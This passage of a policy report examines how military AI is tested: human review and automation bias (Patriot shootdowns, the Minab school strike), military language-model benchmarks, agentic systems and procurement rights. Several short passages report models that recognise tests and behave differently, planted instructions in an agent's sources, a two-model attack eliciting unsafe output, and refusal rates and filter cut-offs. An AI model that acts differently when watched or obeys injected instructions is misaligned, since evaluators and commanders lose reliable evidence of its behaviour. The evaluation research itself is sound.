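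Agencies may lack test records even for AI uses they accept as high-impact. The Treasury's tax inspector general examined five such systems already deployed at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Two had no documented impact assessment and four had no documentation of data-quality tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). Staff said they had checked the data and found it fit for use. That may be true, but without records nobody else can repeat the checks or tell whether the results still hold after an update. The IRS agreed to finish the missing impact assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline.

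## Does human review catch the system's errors?

Supporters of all three views count on people to catch a machine's mistakes, but a person's approval makes a strike safer only if that person would have refused a bad one. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires human judgment over the use of force, supporters of early fielding expect troops to notice faults, and Anthropic would let its model rank targets as long as people made the final decision. Ukrainian drone makers told Air Force Times that they leave the final strike to a person.

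### What a reviewer needs

Suppose targeting software proposes 1,000 sites and 50 of them are wrong. If reviewers catch 90% of the errors, five wrong sites get through. Now suppose that 25 of the 50 errors come from an out-of-date database, and that the reviewers check the proposals against the same database. The entries match the proposals, so the reviewers approve all 25. Even if they catch 90% of the other errors, 27 or 28 wrong sites get through. A second reviewer who uses the same database won't catch the 25 database errors either.

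To catch the system's errors, reviewers need information from another source, such as a recent satellite image, and enough time to use it. They also need the authority to refuse or delay a strike without harming their careers. Even then, the error has to be visible in what they review. A reviewer can easily see that the system has mistaken a cloud for a school bus, but a barracks that has become a clinic may look the same from above.

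People may accept a machine's output when they should question it, which psychologists call automation bias. They may act on wrong advice, or do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when there is good reason to follow it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a highly automated American air-defence system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defence secretary, reviewed both cases. The system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile.

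The crews' job was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The Tornado was probably the aircraft that the system mistook for an anti-radiation missile, because Central Command found that the crew had fired on it "in perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. The command blamed a faulty transponder, which identifies an aircraft as friendly by answering a coded radio signal. The crew would therefore have had a track labelled as a threat and no friendly reply to contradict it.

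They also had few other sources of information to check. The board found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield because air-defence systems didn't reliably share what they had detected. A battery's closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and in some cases even that was weak.

The board described Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic and said the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That makes sense under heavy missile attack, when a slow crew may die. But in 30 days the crews engaged nine ballistic missiles, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two fatal misclassifications amounted to only one per 20,500 sorties, but they meant that crews fired on two friendly aircraft for every nine enemy missiles. The public summary doesn't count how often crews overruled a wrong label, so it doesn't show how well they caught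 errors.

Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's testing office, pointed out that the coalition controlled the sky, so almost any aircraft over Iraq had to be American or British. If Patriot couldn't tell an aircraft from a missile, he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, the crews needed much stricter rules for firing. They would have needed a rule that made them check the system's label against, for example, the object's speed before firing. A rule against shooting at aircraft would not have been enough, because their equipment had labeled the aircraft as missiles.

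The board's most damning finding about testing was that the identification system that should have marked the aircraft as friendly had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it, and the military went to war with the fault uncorrected.

The board wanted operators to have more control, and said this would require new software, displays and training. But more control doesn't always help. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own judgment.

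### Experiments with friendly and enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task. It surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the tail, practised five times with feedback, and then did ten timed rounds. They had ten seconds in some rounds and seven in others, with parts of the aircraft hidden.

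After answering, the person usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change the answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

People switched their answers after 23% of all recommendations. After AI advice, people who knew the least about AI switched about 20% of the time, those with a moderate background in AI switched 25% of the time, and those with the most switched 16% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. People who had got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who had got every round right.

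These rates measure how often participants switched answers, which is good when the new answer is correct. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to take advice from anyone. The experiment is better evidence about who listens to AI than about how often people fail to catch its errors.

Kahn and her co-authors came closer to measuring that in May 2025, when they repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds, in which a careful person could work out the right answer from the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% for the civilians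 (15.0% to 21.3%). Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whereas the civilians switched at nearly the same rate for both.

This is encouraging for the Pentagon because it suggests that soldiers use information about testing when they have it. But the study can't establish that military training caused the difference. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice against 52%, although the estimates adjust for this. They also took the survey three years later, after chatbots had become common.

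The study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which it counts as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right, and keeping a right answer isn't aversion. The figure covers 516 rounds for the cadets, close to the roughly 524 expected if every easier round with AI advice were counted.

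Both experiments also gave reviewers an easier task than most targeting work does. Participants committed to an answer about the aircraft before they received any advice, while an analyst who opens a list of proposed targets sees the software's answer first. The experiments did not test whether people miss targets that the AI fails to flag, or how well they review its advice during a 12-hour shift. The advice was also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. If so, reviewers may become worse at catching errors as the software improves.

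Neither experiment used a language model, which can give its reasons in fluent prose. War on the Rocks argues that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates invite too much deference. In a 2026 case that fits that concern, a US special operations intelligence report written partly with AI wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme, CNN reported in September. People discovered the error through further investigation, but only after planes were in the air to intercept the ship.

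### A thousand targets in a day

War on the Rocks reports that Central Command used Maven and Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. It also reports 13,000 strikes over 38 days. The New York Times (2026) described Claude's part differently, reporting that it "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

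A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Reviewers work in parallel, so the time a person has to check each target depends on how many reviewers are on duty, as the table shows for three rates. The 86-second interval is often mistaken for that time. Maven's managers claim to have reached 5,000 targets in a day, and intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour.

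| Reviewers on duty at any time | 1,000 targets a day | 5,000 targets a day | 1,000 targets an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 minutes | 86 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 6 minutes | 72 seconds |
| 200 | 4.8 hours | 58 minutes | 12 minutes |

These times assume that one person reviews each target and does nothing else. Central Command has not published how many reviewers it had. Before the war, according to Kahn and colleagues, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. This is a gain in efficiency, as the military says, but it also leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

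Outsiders would also need to know how much checking took place before the war. Officials had been developing potential Iranian targets for several years and added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which relays Washington Post reporting. A short final check might be enough for a target that analysts had studied for a month in 2025, but one added a week before the war would need much more. It would be just as useful to know how many proposals reviewers rejected, although rejecting almost none could mean either that the software was very accurate or that the review was a formality.

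### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*.

By March, a preliminary military assessment had found the United States at fault, an official told NPR. In May, the head of Central Command said the full investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July. In October, advisers to Hegseth told staff that the report would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which repeats Bloomberg's reporting. The fullest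 account of what went wrong therefore comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg about the unpublished inquiry.

In their account, the school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances had cut it off from the compound, and commercial satellite pictures from 2018 showed a football field and brightly painted buildings. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

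The New York Times found that targeting officials relied on imagery that was about seven years old and didn't show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial pictures from 2018. Either the military's images were older than reported, or they showed signs of a school that nobody recognised.

Officials also blamed the shorter time for finalising targets, cuts to civilian-protection staff, and overreliance on AI. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or contradictory intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir, which makes the Maven software, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are right, staff were relying on Maven for a check that Palantir had never promised.

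Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, says people kept final authority over what to attack. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that nothing in the reporting shows that an AI system chose the school on its own. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people for the error. Their view is reasonable, because people failed to update the database, and a perfectly accurate image classifier would not have corrected the database.

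But this defence of the software also weakens the case for human review. Semafor reports that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Even an alert, well-trained reviewer who was free to refuse could have approved the strike. Comparing old and new satellite pictures would probably have revealed the walls and the playground, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison.

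Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Palantir has built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. These tools could work well if they search for notes like the one from 2019 or compare the record with a current picture. They would add little if they only recheck the main database. They could also make reviewers less careful, because the staff who expected Maven to catch old intelligence would now have more reason to do so.

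Minab is one case, so it can't show how often reviewers in the campaign caught or missed errors. Nobody has published how many wrong targets the reviewers removed from the list.

### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known claims about hurried review concern Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. Early reports said the people reviewing its output had only seconds for each decision. Two news outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported in 2024 that Lavender had identified 37,000 people as linked to Hamas early in the war. They also reported that the army routinely allowed strikes to kill five to 20 civilians for each suspected militant, and often bombed suspects at home with their families.

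The army denies these claims. It says it assesses every strike to minimise harm to civilians and has no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. Kahn and colleagues also think the claim about seconds was probably wrong. They cite later Washington Post reporting and say the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before a strike.

If they are right, slower review would not have fixed the problem. When commanders lower the confidence they require, more names qualify, and more of them will be wrong. A reviewer can then apply the rule correctly and still approve an attack on the wrong person. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about procedures that require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. In such cases the senior officers who set the rule are at fault, and an experiment on individual reviewers would not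 detect their error.

Time may not have been the main limit on review. Spending five minutes on each of 37,000 names would take about 3,100 hours, or 13 days for 20 people working 12-hour shifts. At an hour per name, the same team would need about five months. Armies decide how much staff time to give to review, and outsiders would need the Israeli army's records to know how much it gave.

### Testing the reviewer and the software together

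Separate tests of people and software don't show how well they perform together. Going by the Army's 2024 comparison, analysts who always deferred to Maven would identify 60% of objects correctly, and analysts who ignored it would identify 84%. Analysts who knew when to trust it could exceed 84%.

Testers could measure how well human review catches errors by running an exercise in which real targeting staff check a list of proposed targets with errors planted among them. Some errors should be obvious, like a truck labelled as a tank. Others should resemble Minab, with a wrong record that another system or a newer picture contradicts. Testers would randomly assign staff to work with or without the software. They would also vary the workload, from perhaps ten targets an hour per person to 50, and test staff in both the first and tenth hours of a shift.

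The most important result would be the share of planted errors that staff catch, broken down by type of error and by workload. Testers would also count the valid targets that staff wrongly reject. They could record how long people spend on each target, whether they check any source besides the software, and what happens when a junior analyst objects to a target that a general wants. If the catch rate fell from 90% at 10 targets an hour to 40% at 50, the commander would know how many reviewers she needs or how far to slow the campaign.

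Errors should be about as rare in a test of human reviewers as in real work, since people who frequently find mistakes stay alert. To show with 95% confidence that reviewers miss fewer than 5% of errors, testers need them to catch all of 59 planted errors. If one target in 50 is wrong, the reviewers would have to check 2,950 targets. A higher error rate would shorten the test but probably overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch in real work.

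Testers can't plant false targets in a live strike list, because if reviewers missed one, the strike could kill people. During a war, a separate team could instead check a random sample of approved targets against fresh imagery before the strikes. This would measure how many errors the ordinary review misses, and might also save lives.

Commanders would have to repeat the exercise when the software changes, because reviewers learn from experience which mistakes to expect from the old version.

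## Can general-purpose models be tested as fast as they change?

Testers can probably rerun an existing test on a new language model within days. But writing a good military test takes months, and some faults appear only after staff have used a model for weeks. By then the vendor may have replaced it, since the leading models change every few months. The Pentagon wants to deploy each new one within 30 days of its release.

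A tank classifier has one task, so when its maker retrains it, testers can show it the same pictures and count the errors again. But staff use a language model to summarise intelligence, draft orders and rank targets, and a good score on one task is weak evidence about the others. The model's answers also depend on the wording of the question, the documents attached and the earlier conversation. An officer who asks "Is this building a lawful target?" may get a different answer from one who asks "Why is this building a lawful target?", because the second question assumes that it is.

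A model can give different answers to the same question. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) asked Claude Opus 5 three times to analyse the same invented crisis in Cuba. A table in the documents named seven partner governments. One of the model's briefs named all seven, while another cited the table three times but mentioned only "willing regional partners". A tester who ran the model once could have concluded either that it names the partners or that it leaves them out. Models also sometimes recognise that they are in a test and behave differently, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

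### What military benchmarks have found

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which lets testers compare models. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in March, tested nine models on 136 scenarios built from real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. The models had to say what a commander should do. Three experts in military law wrote checklists, and three language models used them to grade the answers. Decision quality, scored from 0 to 1, covers the choice of targets, the allocation of forces, timing and the protection of friendly troops. Legal compliance is the share of legal constraints that a model respected.

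| Model, tested January to February 2026 | Decision quality | Legal compliance | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.84 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.79 | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.71 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.69 | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.65 | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.22 | 35.0% | 1.5% |
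| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.19 | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.17 | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Even the best model broke 8% of the legal constraints that applied. Disproportionate force was the most common violation. The last three models, which are small enough to run on a laptop, often authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects them.

Claude's decision quality barely changed when Li and colleagues removed 20% of the sentences in a scenario, but it fell to 0.74 with 40% missing and 0.52 with 60% missing. Contradictions lowered the score more than gaps did, to 0.48 when conflicting reports replaced 40% of the tactical details. The models tended to pick one report and ignore the other, or to rely on a simple comparison such as the number of troops on each side. They seldom became more cautious or asked for more information. An army that tested a model only on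 complete, consistent briefings would not discover these problems.

Limited hardware also reduced performance. Li and colleagues compressed the three small models by storing each internal number in 4 bits instead of 16, and Llama-3.2-3B's legal compliance fell from 31% to 7.5%. The compressed models were faster but still took 17 to 20 seconds on average to reach a decision, and they met a five-second limit in fewer than 15% of scenarios. Few planning decisions have to be made that quickly, however. The small models also performed poorly before compression, and Li and colleagues didn't compress the large ones, so we can't tell from this experiment how much a good model would lose.

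Two weaknesses make the benchmark's ranking less certain. The three models that graded the answers were also among the nine being ranked. Removing names from the scenarios may also not have hidden the real conflicts, because the three commercial models refused every scenario based on the Arab-Israeli conflict and none based on wars in the former Soviet Union. A model that recognised the war may also have memorised how the battle ended. Li and colleagues screened for memorised scenarios, but their more rigorous check worked only on models whose internal probabilities they could read.

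A test's format can matter as much as its subject. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the laws of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average scores ranged from 81% to 95%, and some small models scored around 90%. Each question had three options, so guessing would get a third of them right. Choosing the correct rule from a list is much easier than noticing that a rule applies halfway through planning an attack. Li and colleagues found that most violations occurred because the model hadn't identified the constraint.

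MA-Bench, published in October 2026, tests the newest models on the most demanding task. The task is mission analysis, in which a military staff works out what its orders require before anyone proposes a plan. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, most of whom work for Scale AI, gave 20 models ten invented crises with ten to twelve documents each. They graded the models' briefs against 1,257 requirements written by experts. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62% of the requirements, and GPT-6 Astra met 53%. Across all the models, the pass rate was 58% for facts stated in a single document but 33% for judgements that a planner has to infer.

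About 60% of the failures were omissions, which are hard for a reviewer to catch because she has to think of the missing information herself rather than check a statement against the documents. The average brief also contained about four of the mistakes on the experts' list, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off nine of its 50 briefs mid-sentence, with no refusal message.

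Nobody knows what human planners would score, so 62% isn't necessarily a failing grade. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written briefs for comparison, partly because each one takes a planning team a week or more. Professors at the US Army War College, which teaches senior officers, had been more impressed. In early 2026 they gave four commercial models the college's oral examination and passed them all, according to *Can AI Pass the US Army War College*. Their improvised follow-up questions revealed differences between the models that general-purpose benchmarks had missed.

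### The tests that defence lacks

The military has too few tests like these, according to CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*. The paper found that the number of benchmarking studies of language models on a popular site for research papers grew from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025. Only about 2% of the studies concerned defence, and most of those covered cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Pentagon has published guidelines on testing AI, but they don't include a maintained set of military tasks to test it on.

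The shortage has eased since that count. WARBENCH, ARMOR 2025 and MA-Bench all appeared in 2026, as did *SALUTE* (2026), which tests knowledge of military doctrine and news. But they use different tasks and scoring, and nobody has shown that a high score on any of them leads to better decisions by a real staff.

CSIS wants to fill the gap with a Defense Benchmarking Suite, which universities, companies and government would build together. It also proposes common scoring rules, a shared repository, and tests in war games where information is incomplete and several sides act at once. The Air Force ran a test of this kind in an experiment that put planners under time pressure. An organiser told Breaking Defense that none of the six AI tools was ready for operational use.

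Its most useful proposal is the uplift study, in which people do the same task with and without AI. A model whose drafts are full of gaps still helps if a staff using it produces a sound plan in two days instead of seven. But if the staff copies those gaps into the plan, the model does harm that its benchmark score would not reveal. Such a study could take 20 team-weeks if it used MA-Bench's ten crises and assigned two teams to each, one with the model and one without. Ten teams could finish in two weeks, which fits within 30 days, but at five planners a team, the study would occupy 50 trained officers for every new model. The Pentagon could probably spare that many only for major updates.

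CSIS also suggests judging a model like a junior staff officer, by how well it interprets a commander's intent and handles ambiguity. This is a better guide than a quiz score, but an army gets to know an officer over years, while an update can change every copy of a model overnight. The copies also share the same faults, so a weakness is not limited to one of them as it might be with an officer.

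### What changes when a model can act

An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it use tools, keep notes and choose its next step. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, whose agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

One test run of an agent covers only one path. An agent that takes 20 steps, with three sensible choices at each, could follow about 3.5 billion paths (3²⁰). Small error rates also compound. If each step is right 99% of the time and the agent never corrects itself, it will complete 20 steps without an error 82% of the time, and 100 steps only 37% of the time. Agents sometimes fix their errors, but an early mistake can also cause later ones.

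Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined what this does to established testing methods. They identified seven properties that make agents hard to test:

- An agent keeps a memory from one session to the next.
- It can change its priorities without an order.
- It can gain access to more tools and databases after approval.
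- It can take actions that nobody listed in advance.
- It chooses which sources to consult.
- Random variation accumulates, because each step builds on the last.
- It can delegate work to other agents, usually in ordinary language.

They then took 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and found that the practices rest on eight assumptions about the system under test, all of which agents weaken.

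| Testers assume that | Why this can fail with an agent |
|---|---|
| They can sort its behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | Two orders to move a unit look alike, but one leaves the main attack unprotected |
| They know its inputs in advance | It finds its own sources, and an enemy can hide instructions in them |
| It connects to a fixed set of systems | New tools and agents can join after the test |
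| Repeated runs are independent samples of a stable process | Each step depends on earlier ones, and memory links one run to the next |
| A result stays valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes its behaviour, while the software version stays the same |
| Its objective stays fixed | It reorders priorities, and a sensible adjustment can look just like a misread order |
| Parts that work alone will work together | Supply and strike plans can each be valid but assume different timetables |
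| A person can supervise it | It can produce recommendations faster than staff can judge them |

The difficulty is clearest in the assumption about how long a result stays valid. Suppose a navy tests an agent that tracks the ships around a task group. The agent starts with an empty memory and labels 95% of ships correctly, so the navy approves it. On its first Monday at sea, the agent receives a faint radar echo from something slow and infers that it is a fishing boat. It saves "fishing boat" without recording that this was a guess.

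On Tuesday a new watch officer reads the label as an observation. The agent also uses the label as if it were confirmed and sends the patrol aircraft a request to look elsewhere, so nobody takes the photograph that would have corrected it. After a month, the agent's memory holds hundreds of such guesses, and each affects where it looks next. The 95% applies to an agent with an empty memory, which the navy no longer has, but the navy's rules call for a new test when the software changes, and the software hasn't changed.

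The navy could wipe the memory every morning, but it bought the agent partly to carry knowledge from one watch to the next. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved agent and running a sample of the live inputs through it. If the copy reports "unknown" and the agent at sea reports "fishing boat", someone can investigate. The comparison doesn't show which is right, since the agent at sea may have learned something true. It would help if the agent saved the source with each memory, but few systems in use seem to do that.

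*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* is based on a document review and interviews with about a dozen experts, and included no tests of agents. It can show that a good test result supports weaker conclusions for an agent than for a radar, but not how often agents fail in command posts. Secret programmes may already have solved some of these problems.

Experimental evidence supports at least one of the concerns, that a system built from safe parts may be unsafe. In a study that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker who combined two models got unsafe outputs 43% of the time, although each model alone produced them less than 3% of the time. The study involved a deliberate attack and did not test a military system, but it shows why testers need to test the whole system.

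### Four ways to keep up

| Remedy | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Regression suite: the same tasks, run on every update | Tasks that the old version did well and the new one does badly | Tasks nobody included, and changes in an agent's memory |
| Staged release: a few users first, on low-risk work | Problems with real documents, tools and habits | Rare faults, and errors that users don't notice |
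| Monitoring in use | Sudden changes in the tools an agent uses or the steps it takes | Slow decline, and answers that were wrong from the start |
| Evaluators with access to classified work | Errors on real plans and intelligence | Whatever they lack the time or staff to test |

Regression suites are the quickest tests to use. The Pentagon was already comparing new Claude models with earlier baselines before it banned Claude. Testers need more tasks to detect smaller declines. With about 60 tasks per version, they have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 70%, at the usual 5% significance level. For a fall from 90% to 85%, they need nearly 700 per version. Five people could grade 700 short answers in a week, at 15 minutes each.

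Writing the tasks takes much longer. Each WARBENCH scenario needed three to five hours of checking and expert annotation. At that rate, 700 scenarios would take 2,100 to 3,500 hours, or two to three months for a team of seven. The team would also have to keep the tasks private, because developers can train on published ones. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues published all of theirs so that others can test the next model.

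Language models can speed up grading if people check their work. In a sample of 27 scenarios, Li and colleagues found that model graders agreed with human experts 89% of the time when given an expert checklist, compared with 71% without one. Agents are harder to grade because the grader has to judge the steps an agent takes as well as the result. Richard and colleagues cite research in which altering an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised a grader's false-positive rate by up to 90%. They would use such graders to find problems but not to certify a system.

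A staged release needs little extra staff, but it takes time. If 50 people each make 20 requests a day, they will make 10,000 in two working weeks. That is enough to trigger a fault that affects one request in 1,000, though somebody has to notice it. A fault that affects one request in 100,000 probably won't appear in that time.

Monitoring has to continue for as long as the system is in use. The software logs which tools an agent calls and in what order, and raises an alarm when the pattern moves outside its normal range. Testers first have to run the same task many times to find that range. Nobody yet knows how large a change should trigger a new test, which Richard and colleagues call a primary unresolved issue. If the normal range adapts to recent behaviour, a slow decline can come to count as normal, which is another reason to keep a frozen copy. Richard and colleagues give no staffing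 figures. They suggest borrowing an idea from medical regulation, in which a maker agrees in advance on a limited range of changes it may make.

Public benchmarks can't include real planning documents, which are too sensitive to publish. Evaluators with security clearances could test a model on last year's plans and ask the officers who wrote them what the model had missed. But a clearance takes most of a year, according to War on the Rocks, and accrediting the Pentagon's own computing facilities for classified or complex work can take more than two years. The Pentagon's responsible AI office began to build clearer testing processes in spring 2026, then lost staff to a buyout programme and an order to return to the office. For now, the Pentagon relies on benchmarks that vendors supply.

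President Trump's Memorandum 11 calls for a reserve corps of outside technical experts, which could help if Congress funds it. The Pentagon would have to recruit and clear these experts well before it needs them, because an evaluator hired to test today's model will probably get her security clearance after the vendor has replaced that model.

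## Can a government buyer rely on the vendor's evidence?

A buyer can rely on a vendor's test results if someone else can repeat them, which depends largely on the purchase agreement. An agency that signs an agreement without the right to run its own tests may later need the vendor's permission, software and old test data to check even one score.

The best public evidence on these agreements comes from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). GAO studied 13 AI purchases in depth and read 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025. The buyers were the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of the whole government. GAO chose the purchases for variety, so we can't use them to estimate how common a problem is. Officials at all four agencies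 and at the Commerce Department said they had trouble working out how to test AI before and after signing.

### How the form of a purchase limits testing

An agency has the most control when it awards a new contract under the standard federal procurement rules, because it writes the requirements and can specify the tests and who runs them. But VA leaders told GAO that such contracts can take two years to award. A language model tested at the start would be several versions out of date by the end.

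Placing an order on an existing contract is much faster, because GSA or another agency has already approved the vendors and agreed prices. The buyer also gets that contract's terms. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ordered a generative AI tool this way to help communities write plans for reducing disaster risks, because it would have missed its deadlines with a new contract. The existing contract limited the AI terms FEMA could add, and officials found they couldn't require the vendor to test the tool after the award to improve it. FEMA had retired the tool by February 2026, though GAO doesn't connect this to the lack of testing.

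Agencies will probably make more purchases the way FEMA did. In 2025 the White House told them to buy commercial products wherever they could and to move more of their purchasing to GSA. If GSA leaves a testing right out of a shared contract, every agency that orders through that contract may have the same problem.

Sometimes an agency gets AI it never asked for. GSA bought software to track building maintenance, and the vendor offered a chatbot as an extra. No requirement described what the chatbot should do, so GSA had no agreed standard to test it against.

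The Pentagon often uses other transaction agreements, which are generally outside the federal procurement rules, for research, prototypes and follow-on production. In July 2025 it signed four with leading AI companies, including Anthropic, each worth up to $200 million, though actual spending may be far lower. Such agreements attract companies that dislike the government's usual accounting and intellectual-property rules. But they don't automatically include the standard clauses that protect the buyer, so officials have to decide which protections to negotiate. Depending on their skill and how much time they have, officials could get better testing rights than a standard contract provides, or none. GAO doesn't describe the testing terms of the four agreements.

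An agency's ability to repeat a vendor's test also depends on whether it buys a copy of the software or a service. Most of the agreements in GAO's sample were for continuing services, which GAO thinks are often the better choice because AI needs continuous assessment and support. But a vendor that runs the model on its own computers can replace the version that produced the advertised score. A subscriber can then repeat the test only if the vendor has kept the old version available, while an agency with its own copy can still run it a year later.

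Agencies also often buy language models through resellers or inside another company's software, as Central Command did when it used Claude through Maven. In those cases, what the agency can learn depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate with the seller, as the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) points out in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). A clause that GSA introduced in autumn 2026 can make sellers responsible even for models they don't control, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). But sellers may still have to rely on the developer to tell them when a model has changed.

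### Data rights and lost lessons

Data rights determine who may use, copy and share the data and software under a contract. A buyer may need these rights to test a system, because testing can require keeping its output, comparing it with later output and showing it to an outside expert. FEMA failed to secure some of these rights when it bought software that assesses storm damage from aerial images, so it couldn't share the software's output with other federal agencies or the states. Those partners might have been able to check the output against what their own staff saw on the ground.

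Maven's managers struggled to decide which rights they needed to keep future contracts competitive. They held a two-day meeting of lawyers, contracting staff and programme officials on the question, and afterwards still wanted more training on AI contracts. The Pentagon had also funded Maven at first without well-defined requirements, to get the software quickly. Officials then couldn't hold vendors to weekly deliveries, because the contracts didn't specify clearly enough what was due. They have since written more specific data terms and started adding performance requirements to follow-on contracts.

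Other buyers could learn from Maven's experience, but none of the four agencies systematically recorded such lessons. FEMA staff noticed that the damage-assessment model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but didn't document this feedback, and FEMA extended its use of the vendor for another year before retiring the system. VA dropped a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking because the improvement was too small to justify the cost. VA didn't record what it had learned from the tool, although it had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention.

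All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to start collecting lessons. The Pentagon began a similar effort in June 2022, when it ordered a toolkit of standard contract language for AI, including clauses on testing and data rights. The toolkit was still in development in September 2025.

### What the purchasing memorandum requires

The main rules for civilian purchases are in OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22. Under the memorandum, agencies "must, to the greatest extent practicable, test proposed solutions" when they evaluate bids. GAO's summary table understates this by listing testing before award among the things the memorandum encourages. But an agency short of time or experts can argue that testing wasn't practicable.

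| Step | Force in M-25-22 |
|---|---|
| Test the systems on offer before choosing one | Required as far as practicable |
| See a demonstration in conditions close to those of real use | Recommended where practicable |
| Use data that the agency has defined in independent evaluations | Required |
| Keep that data hidden from the vendor and as close as possible to the data in real use | Recommended |
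| Get access and time for an independent evaluation | Required, unless the agency lets the vendor do the testing and monitors it closely |
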